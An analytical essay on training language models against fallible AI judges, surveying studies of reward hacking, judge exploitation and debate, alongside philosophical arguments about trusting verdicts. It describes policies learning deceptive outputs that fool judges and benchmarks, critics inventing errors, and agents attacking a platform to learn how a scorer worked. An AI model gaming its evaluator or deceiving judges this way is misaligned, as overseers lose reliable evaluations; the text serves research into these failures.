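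Optimisation makes an error that exploits the judge common only if the error scores higher than the correct answers. If 50 correct answers tie with the exploit for the top score and the developer picks one of the 51 at random, the exploit has a 1 in 51 chance of being picked. A judge that only accepts or rejects produces many such ties. Suppose 60% of outputs are correct and 0.1% are exploits, and the judge accepts 95% of correct outputs, 5% of ordinary errors and every exploit. Exploits then make up 0.17% of accepted outputs, however many the developer samples.

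Asking the same judge repeatedly, as the DeepSeek system did with its 64 checks, can remove this protection. If a judge rejects correct proofs at random 5% of the time, a correct proof passes all 64 checks less than 4% of the time, while an exploit always passes. With the same starting mix, exploits would make up about 4% of the proofs that passed every check. Real rejections are less random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that repeated verdicts on the same output are not independent. Many correct proofs would therefore pass every time, but the later checks would also add less evidence than independent checks would.

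On hard problems, repeated sampling can make accepted errors common even if the judge has no exploits and errs only at random. Suppose a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The developer keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer. The chance of ending up with a wrong answer that the judge accepted is 5% with one attempt and 84% with up to 100 attempts.

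*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that an accepted answer is wrong:

(1 − α)ε / ρ

Here α is the share of the policy's answers that are correct, ε is the judge's false positive rate, and ρ is the share of answers the judge accepts. When ρ is small, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems likewise found that the more attempts a problem had needed, the larger the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Language models that did the same rechecking underestimated this share.

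A developer who tries only a few samples may not notice the effect of false positives. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that they lower the success rate by at most the number of samples times the false positive rate. With many samples, false positives cap the success rate, at 16% for the hard problem above. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that stopping early can be best even if computation is free. When a wrong answer was penalised four times as heavily as a correct one was rewarded, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested.

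### Training on verdicts

When a developer picks the best of many samples, the policy stays the same for the next task. Training carries the effect of selection forward. In a simple version, the policy writes many outputs, the developer keeps those the judge accepts, and the policy then learns to write outputs like them. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) models repeated retraining of this kind. Each round multiplies an output's share by a weight that reflects how strongly the selection favours it, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. If the weight is the judge's acceptance rate, the new share of outputs of kind i is

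pᵢ′ = pᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ

where pᵢ is the old share and aᵢ is the rate at which the judge accepts outputs of that kind.

In the earlier example, the policy's outputs are 60% correct answers, 39.9% ordinary errors and 0.1% exploits. The yes-or-no judge accepts 95% of the correct answers, 5% of the ordinary errors and 100% of the exploits. The accepted outputs in each group are therefore 57%, 1.995% and 0.1% of all outputs, which add up to about 59.1%. Dividing each figure by that total gives the group's share after one round. The table continues the calculation.

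| Rounds | Correct | Ordinary errors | Exploits | Judge accepts | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 59% | 95% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 92% | 95% |
| 3 | 99.8% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 97.9% | 0% | 2.1% | 95% | 93% |
| 100 | 78.0% | 0% | 22.0% | 96% | 74% |
| about 125 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 98% | 48% |
| 200 | 2.1% | 0% | 97.9% | over 99% | 2% |

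The training works extremely well for three rounds, but then the policy gets worse while the judge accepts more and more of its outputs. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. After about 125 rounds, exploits are as common as correct answers. The judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and all of the exploits, so its accuracy is about 48%, even though it treats each kind of output exactly as it did at the start.

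The decline starts so early because the judge is good at removing ordinary errors. By the third round these errors have nearly vanished, and about 95% of the few remaining wrong outputs are exploits. The judge's false positive rate has therefore risen from 5% to slightly more than 95%, so it is now slightly more likely to accept a wrong output than a correct one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied this kind of turning point in a mathematical model of a common training method. They compare training to natural selection, since outputs that score above average spread and the rest die out. What matters in their model is Youden's index,

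J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The share of wrong outputs shrinks towards zero if J is positive and grows towards 100% if J is negative. When a judge's errors are purely random, J stays constant and a bad judge mostly just slows the training. In the calculation above, a judge that accepted 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones at random would still raise the share of correct answers from 60% to 99%, but it would need 23 rounds. A judge that accepted 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones would need two.

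So a judge that wrongly accepts half of all errors can train a nearly perfect policy, while one that wrongly accepts only about one in twenty can ruin a policy. Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift during training. If they do, J shows only whether the policy is improving or getting worse at that moment. In the example, J starts at 0.90 and falls below zero by the third round. A developer who measured it once, before training, would have expected the policy to keep improving.

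If exploits started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, they would take about 260 rounds to catch up with the correct answers instead of 125. The time also depends on how often the judge rejects correct answers. If it accepted 99% of them instead of 95%, exploits starting at one in a thousand would need about 640 rounds. If it accepted all of them, exploits would never gain on them, so in this example exploits spread because the judge sometimes rejects good work. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a related general result. Under its assumptions, repeated retraining on selected outputs pushes the average reward towards the maximum, until only outputs with that reward are left. In this example, only exploits have the maximum reward.

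The example treats a policy as three separate kinds of output, but in a real policy, making one kind rarer also affects similar kinds. Developers also often limit how far training can move a policy, and a real training step usually changes it much less than one round in the example does. An exploit that the policy never writes can't earn a reward, so it can't spread this way. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that rare patterns that went with wrong answers tended to fade during training, even though their judge rewarded them. But they also found that training could collapse completely when the initial false positive rate was very low. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers, including AI judges, and concluded that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the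 policy can find and reproduce it.

### Which forms of Goodhart's law break safety?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is now a general name for what happens when people optimise a measure instead of the thing they care about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The paper does not discuss the safety condition on knowledge, so applying that condition to its categories is an inference.

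In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting high scores selects both good outputs and lucky errors. Suppose quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. An output that scores four points above average is then expected to be only two points better than average, though there is only about a 0.2% chance that it is worse than average. A developer's belief that the output is better than average may well be safe, but a belief that it is four points better is not. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to beat, since one can use probability theory to discount high scores.

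That remedy depends on very large errors being very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. In what they call the weak form of the law, optimising the measure too far is useless for the true goal, while in the strong form, which long tails make more likely, it does harm. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 outputs and gets the top score is such an extreme error, and choosing the best of 1,000 samples will often select it.

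Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves outputs into a region where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Similarly, a judge's score may track quality among ordinary outputs but not among the very highest-scoring ones. Safety then fails, because the engineer's method now leads her to outputs on which the judge is often wrong. The change in behaviour can be sharp, as *Embedded Agency* notes, so she may get no warning.

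In causal Goodhart, someone's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose a company's judge responds only to numbered steps, and the company tells every model to number its steps. Good and bad solutions then have the same layout, so the judge accepts nearly everything, and even its correct acceptances are unsafe.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. The best-known example is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Relying on the judge becomes unsafe if the agent can find outputs that fool the judge and has a reason to submit them.

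The four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant say. Training on a judge's verdicts can start with regressional Goodhart, since the developer rewards some outputs that scored well only by luck. As the policy produces more of those outputs, it may begin to produce kinds of output on which the judge fails. The reward also changes what the policy produces, much as the bounty on cobras led people to breed them.

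### Does a judge have to resist every attack?

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh argues that a model can give people knowledge even if someone could trick it. People can't always tell a convincing lie from the truth either, and a zoo could fool its visitors by painting mules to look like zebras. But visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras, because nobody there is painting mules. On this view, whether a model gives people knowledge depends on how likely an attack is where the model is used. A hospital could protect its diagnoses by keeping outsiders away from its X-ray files, even if its model would misread an altered image.

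The three-part example supports this as long as nobody trains the policy on the judge's verdicts. Exploits are only 0.17% of accepted outputs, so they are remote if an error counts as close when its probability, given the verdict, is above 5%. An engineer can then learn that an answer is correct from the judge's verdict of "correct", although anyone who knew the judge's fault could fool it.

Pritchard's idea of closeness is harsher and seems to make the engineer's belief unsafe from the start. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an exploit is as close as a lottery win. This is hard to accept, because almost nobody could then learn anything about randomly sampled text from a fallible judge. The probability threshold seems the better guide here, despite its trouble with real lotteries.

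Once training starts, the two measures soon agree. After 67 rounds, exploits make up more than 5% of the outputs that the judge accepts. On the threshold view, everything it accepts is then accepted unsafely, including correct answers, which are still about 95% of the policy's outputs. Vandenburgh's argument depends on how likely an input is to fool the model, and training can raise that probability as effectively as an attacker could, even if nobody intends to deceive the judge.

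In the fake-barn county, the façades are the same whoever drives past. Training on a judge's verdicts is more like a county where builders tear down every façade that drivers see through and put up more copies of the ones that fool them. Even a driver with excellent eyesight would eventually be surrounded by façades she could not recognise, even if no builder had tried to exploit the limits of her eyesight.

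Vandenburgh grants in a note that a model may need to resist attacks in general if nobody can secure its inputs and its adversaries are likely to be sophisticated. His example is detecting bots on social media. Training a policy on a judge's verdicts is similar, because the policy produces the judge's inputs. The developer can't secure those inputs the way a hospital can lock outsiders out of its files, because keeping the policy away from the judge would end the training.

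A judge's role therefore affects how resistant to exploitation it needs to be. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model that directly provides its training signal than one whose output is largely independent of its training goal. The risk also depends on the system's ability, including the computing power it has for finding an exploit. The same judge could be adequate for reporting on a finished policy but not for training it, or for training a weak policy but not a stronger one.

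A deliberate adversary poses a further problem because it can study the judge to find something the judge will wrongly accept, rather than waiting for an exploit to turn up by chance. After OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. An agent that learns this may write an exploit that no earlier policy would have produced in a million samples. The number of past exploits is then a poor guide to how many to expect, since that depends on what the agent has discovered and whether it has a reason to use it.

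Vandenburgh's claim still holds, but it is less reassuring than it first seems. A judge need only resist the attacks that are likely where it is used, and during training these include any exploit that the policy can reach and that earns more reward than honest work.

### Safety belongs to the judge and the policy together

Whether a judge's verdicts are safe therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge. The judge that accepts every two-digit sum gives safe verdicts when the policy almost never makes a mistake, while a much more careful judge with one fault can give unsafe verdicts if training has made outputs that trigger that fault common. A claim such as "this judge is 95% accurate" is incomplete without details of which policy wrote the outputs, at what stage of its training, and how they were selected. An engineer reading the best of 1,000 samples needs to know the judge's accuracy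 on outputs selected that way.

We usually treat a thermometer's accuracy as a property of the thermometer alone. We can do this because the weather doesn't change in response to the readings. If hot days became more common whenever a thermometer misread them as mild, we would have to know something about the weather before trusting the thermometer.

The nearest case in the philosophical literature is Temp, whose hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match a broken thermometer, so that its readings are true. Training on a judge's verdicts similarly changes the outputs to suit the judge, but it makes the verdicts favourable, not necessarily true. In the first three rounds of the example, most accepted outputs are correct, so most favourable verdicts are true. As exploits spread, more of the favourable verdicts are false.

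This difference also means that a check can expose the judge's errors but not the fault in Temp's broken thermometer, which would agree with a working one every time he looked. If experts graded the policy's outputs after 100 rounds, they would find that about a fifth were wrong and that the judge had accepted all of those. If they instead graded outputs saved from before the training, they would find that the judge was still 95% accurate.

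## What happens when models are trained against AI judges?

In the worked example with three kinds of output, training first improved the policy and then ruined it, while the judge accepted more and more of what the policy wrote. Researchers have looked for this pattern in real training runs. To see it, they need a better measure of quality than the judge, such as an answer key or a stronger model.

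Much of this work follows the design of an experiment at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human opinion and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised language models against these smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the team chose the best of many samples, the gain in gold score followed the formula R = d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the policy's usual ones, and α and β are constants for each reward model. The gain is therefore largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work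 found the same rise and fall with a training method that uses no separate reward model.

### Judges that looked equally good

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied this design to newer judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained much smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold standard's reasoning. The team then used the judges to train three small policies, and the gold standard scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

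Most policies trained against judges that did not reason eventually got the judge's top score of 9, but their gold-standard scores fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the fall, and penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point didn't prevent it either. Policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters did far better. Their gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply.

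A developer could hardly have predicted this from the usual test. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold standard before any policy trained against it, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falling |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading guides | 89.7 | Falling |
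| 4B, reasoning not copied from gold standard | 85.1 | Falling |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from gold standard | 86.0 | Falling |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gold standard | 85.9 | Rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gold standard | 89.3 | Rising |

The judge with the highest agreement was one of those whose policies lost favour. The two 4B judges' agreement scores were less than a point apart, but one judge's policies gained favour while the other's lost it.

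The researchers then read the successful policies' outputs. One policy consistently used the same kind of deception in the 100 or so outputs they checked, earning high scores without doing what the user had asked. The researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to warn against such outputs, but it still gave them high scores.

A judge that had played no part in the training also favored the deceptive policy. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The deceptive policy, which has only 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of the creative writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model, and just behind OpenAI's o3. It won only 39% on the benchmark's set of hard prompts, and the other two policies did less well. But when the team repeated the training with a judge that compared pairs of responses,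 the resulting policy scored 91% and 86% on the two sets, again by deception.

The gold standard's rising scores were therefore not evidence that the policy had improved. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges had learned the gold standard's weaknesses along with its preferences. If so, comparing their scores with the gold standard's would not have exposed the errors they shared. A developer who saw the training judge, the gold standard and GPT-4.1 all give the policy high scores would have had three reasons to believe, falsely, that it had improved.

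The judges in this experiment are now old, and stronger ones may resist this deception. The study also measured quality almost entirely by models' judgments, so it can't show how much the policies really improved before they began to deceive.

### Which flaw does a policy exploit first?

Liu and colleagues discovered the deception only after training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit before training began. They studied judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Earlier work had shown that such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them at all. The team took 14 kinds of these empty answers and calculated an exposure for each:

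exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of responses the policy writes in one training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that are a given kind of empty answer, and f is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards per step for that kind of answer.

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 4% are empty answers of one kind and the judge accepts 30% of these, the exposure is about 3.1 accepted empty answers per step. If 1% are of another kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is about 2.3. The policy should exploit the first flaw sooner, even though a test of the judge alone would show it accepting the second kind three times as often.

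The researchers found only 19 empty answers among 174,760 responses that the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote on its own. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have had a total exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the flaws by first training the policy on examples in which each kind of empty answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, and they rotated the percentages so that each kind appeared at all three. They then ran 36 training runs with seven judges. They counted a flaw as exploited if accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next check.

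The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw with the highest false positive rate was exploited first in only six, and the kind that the policy wrote most often in two. In six further runs, the team planted just two flaws, chosen so that exposure predicted one would be exploited first and either the false positive rate or how often the policy wrote each kind predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. It was also correct in three of four runs in which the team blocked one flaw by rule. In the fourth, the policy exploited the flaw ranked third.

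Exposure describes only the start of training. In several runs, a second flaw later overtook the first because the judge accepted it more often. Once the first kind of empty answer makes up most of the policy's output, only a kind of answer that the judge accepts even more often can score above average. Exploits overtook correct answers in the worked example through the same selection.

A model can learn to exploit a flaw in its judge while that flaw is still rare among accepted answers. The rarest flaw to be exploited was rewarded 1.92 times per step. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems, roughly 50 per step, so a flaw this rare made up about 4% of what they accepted. If an error must exceed 5% to count as a close possibility, that flaw on its own was a remote one when training began.

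Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and never on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. During training, the policy writes eight responses to each problem, and the training method credits each response according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. When nearly all the responses fail, that average is low, so an empty answer that the judge accepts gets a lot of credit. Each accepted empty answer counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

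These results all come from one small policy with planted flaws. In the three control runs without them, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The study is good evidence about which flaw a policy will exploit first if it already produces several, but weak evidence about how often exploitation happens in ordinary training. A stronger policy might also find a flaw that no one has listed.

### Does a more accurate judge help?

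The judges that Lyu and colleagues tested included an older judge and a newer one made by training it further. The newer judge was more accurate, at 97.9% against 93.3%. Yet on hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the older judge in only one of three, even though both faced the same starting policies. The newer judge was much worse at rejecting some empty answers. It accepted one kind on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the older judge.

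Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that better judges held up better when models were trained against them. Wang trained two small policies on school mathematics, using eight judges that did not see the reference answers. In all 11 policy–judge pairs for which Wang recorded acceptance rates, the judge accepted more answers by the end of training. But average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairs. A control run suggests that the judges were part of the reason, since the larger policy gained about five points when the rewards came from an answer key. The smaller policy gained little even then.

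The damage varied widely between judges. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept all of its answers. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the same policy's accuracy stayed at 33%. Across the 12 pairs, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers late in training. The correlation was −0.69, although with so few pairs it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14.

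These results probably differ because the kinds of error differed. In Wang's experiment, judges mostly accepted fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. One was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. The policies made mistakes like this from the start, so a test on their answers could reveal which judges missed them. The empty answers were so rare before planting that a judge could accept most of them and still score well on an accuracy test. A high score therefore gives some protection against mistakes that a policy already makes often, but very little against those it has hardly begun to make.

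Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a judge scores different outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. This can happen when the accurate model ranks outputs correctly but scores them almost the same, which leaves the policy little to learn from. The paper also notes that more accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit.

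### Letting a critic argue with the policy

A weak judge might catch more errors if someone pointed them out. Debate relies on this idea: two AI models argue in front of a judge who may know less than either of them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate at Google DeepMind on hard competition-style mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. The model being trained, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below the judge's level but soon overtook it.

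In the ordinary set-up, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward, r, was the share of favourable votes. In the debate, a second copy of the policy read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 − r, so it earned more when the judge cast more votes against the solution. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results.

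Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became more favourable while their correlation with the truth steadily fell. The policy's accuracy peaked and then declined, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained text meant to sway the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained correlated with the truth for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak.

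The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues think that avoiding the decline matters more than the extra two points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't know when to stop.

Some of this stability may simply be because the policy had less opportunity to find the judge's faults in the same number of steps. To keep the debate stable, the team made each training update a quarter of its usual size and used only half of each batch to train the policy to write solutions. However, this would not obviously explain the higher peak.

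The team also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge deteriorated faster, but a critique slowed its decline, and letting the policy reply to the critique slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, the policy was nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and a critique. Adding the reply made no difference with the normal judge.

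Debate failed in several other versions of the experiment. When the critic could write as much as it liked, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Allowing draws, or using a critic that did not train alongside the policy, worked no better than having no critic. Showing the judge two competing solutions without a critic sped up exploitation of the judge. The team thinks that debate training with current models will usually lead debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

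The critics did not become honest either. Some were instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but attacking earned more reward, and eventually they almost never conceded that a solution was correct. They often invented errors when arguing before the weakened judge. The policy still improved, perhaps because solutions with real mistakes were easier to attack. In a separate test, the team rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones accurately. Part of the difficulty may have been that the judge was hard to persuade even when the critic was right.

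Other work on debate gives mixed results. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues, in a similar experiment, found that accuracy rose but exploitation by the critic worsened. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debate without training, and its results fit the hypothesis that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is unclear whether any of this carries over from mathematics to questions without a definite answer, where a judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

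### When an imperfect judge was good enough

Some models have learned well from very unreliable rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write short Python programs, using automated tests to supply the reward. The model wrote a group of programs for each task, and the researchers reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups, so that failures counted as passes and passes as failures. With 20% of the groups reversed, the model ended within one percentage point of a model trained on correct results. With 30% reversed, it ended within about two. These figures are uncertain, and at 20% the true effect could plausibly be a loss of almost three points.

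A short calculation shows why so many errors did so little harm. Let A be the credit that a program would receive for doing better or worse than the others in its group. A reversal changes A to −A. If reversals happen with probability p, the average credit is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.3, training still pushes in the right direction on average, but at 40% of its normal strength. The push disappears at p = 0.5, where Youden's index is zero. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary in programming experiments with artificial errors.

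Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score on the real tests rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.871. Training with the real tests as the reward reached a peak of 0.900, so the judge produced about 93% of the gain. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's own scores rose. The team did only one run with each judge. Still, this comparison is more relevant to AI judges than the random reversals are, because a judge may reward the same mistake whenever it appears, while random errors fall on different programs each time.

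In experiments with arithmetic problems, Egashira and colleagues found that such persistent errors could do no harm, stall improvement or make performance collapse. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, the policy learned to avoid that format. When it accepted answers that were close to the right number, the policy improved for a while and then stalled. By about step 50, the checker accepted nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, so becoming more exact earned little extra reward. Performance collapsed when the checker rewarded a habit that interfered with doing the sums. A checker that accepted near misses unevenly around the right number could also cause a collapse, while one that accepted them evenly caused only a stall, even though it made more errors.

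Persistent errors did little harm in an experiment with a real set of programming tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained one small model on a widely used set with about three tests per task, and another on a stricter set with about 105. After 400 steps, the second model was only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks, and the true difference was unlikely to be more than 0.75. Yet when Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, close to half were wrong. The rest reflected problems with the tests. The share of programs that passed only the original tests did not grow during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes.

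These errors may have stayed rare because they were hard to reuse. A wrong program that passes three weak tests on one task gets no reward on the next, while an AI judge may accept the same empty answer on hundreds of problems. Unlike the exploits in the worked example, wrong programs also have no advantage over correct ones, because correct programs normally pass the weak tests every time. Zhang's result concerns small models and a fixed set of tests, so it doesn't show that an AI judge with as many errors would be equally harmless.

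Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used AI judges to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. The judge decided which checklist items each response satisfied, and a panel of three stronger models checked these decisions. On medical questions, the weaker of two judges agreed with the panel on 83% of items and the stronger one on 92%.

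At regular intervals during training, the researchers examined the checklist items that a judge had newly begun to credit. In medicine, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The policies' scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, followed the same pattern. The policy trained on the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained on the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake as the weaker one, such as crediting an item when the response met only part of it. But its mistakes did not become more common, and its policy kept getting better at what the checklists measured.

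However, the checklists left out things that mattered. When strong models compared responses without a checklist, they preferred the untrained policy's responses even to those of the policy trained on the stronger judge. Training had made the responses more complete, but less concise, relevant and factually accurate. HealthBench also uses checklists, so it could easily have missed this. A developer can therefore be wrong to believe that a response is better even when the judge's verdict that it covers each item is true, and even safe.

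## Must we know that a verdict is right, or are good odds enough?

An engineer might not care whether an AI evaluator's verdicts give her knowledge. If 95% of them are right and she can tolerate that error rate, it isn't obvious why she should want more. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued for decades about the similar question of whether a court may hold someone liable only because the odds are against them.

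### The Blue Bus

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of a case in which a bus causes harm and a court has to decide whether it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says it was a Blue Bus. In the other, nobody saw the bus, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily rely on the witness but typically refuse to hold the company liable on its market share alone, even though the risk of blaming the wrong company is 30% in both versions.

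If we say that only the witness's evidence is about this particular bus, we still have to explain what makes it so. The two kinds of evidence are also more alike than they seem, since we can rely on a witness only because people generally see and remember fairly well. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, similarly argues that a judge who denies someone bail because of their addiction, unemployment and manner in court relies on generalisations just as much as a risk-assessment algorithm does.

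In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh explains the courts' reluctance with a norm, accepted by many philosophers, that people should stop inquiring into a claim and act on it only if they know it is true. The court can't know from the market share whose bus it was, so it should look for a witness before it punishes anyone. Under a related norm, people should believe only what they know. Vandenburgh takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as enough for belief, so he concludes that users should trust an algorithm only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. By the same standard, he says, we shouldn't trust someone who knows what they are talking about 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%.

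An AI judge's verdicts could rest on statistics alone, as market-share evidence does. Suppose the judge can see which model wrote a solution, and it returns "correct" whenever that model is right 95% of the time. An engineer could sensibly bet on any of these verdicts, but according to the knowledge norm, she should not treat any of them as settled.

The norm seems too strict at first, because people often act on things they don't know. For example, someone might take an umbrella when there is a 40% chance of rain. A defender can reply that this person knows it might well rain and acts on that knowledge. But by the same reasoning, if the engineer knows that a solution is 95% likely to be correct, and that is good enough for her purpose, she can act on that knowledge without knowing that the solution is correct.

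### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek defend a less demanding standard for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). On their view, called computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. A good score on a hand-picked test may not establish reliability. Better evidence could include a history of successful use or the support of experts in the field.

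Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning. He argues that people can justifiably believe an algorithm's output without seeing how it works inside, but its makers must have built and maintained it using what he calls reliability indicators. These cover technical performance, good scientific practice with computers, and social checks such as a research community's scrutiny. People trust microscopes on similar grounds, because makers build them according to the laws of optics, trained users know what to look for, and other scientists can reject a supposed observation.

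Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still were not justified in believing that anyone was a criminal because of their facial features, however accurate the network was. He adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

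This is a surprising conclusion for a reliabilist. Durán defines an algorithm as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, and a network that was right about 95% of faces everywhere would qualify. He could answer that reliability is a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, and that a score on one collection of photographs is poor evidence of it. But then he objects only to the evidence for the network's accuracy, and his objection would disappear if the accuracy held up elsewhere. If he thinks the belief would be unjustified even then, he is asking for more than reliability, which brings his view closer to Vandenburgh's.

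### Weighing the costs of error

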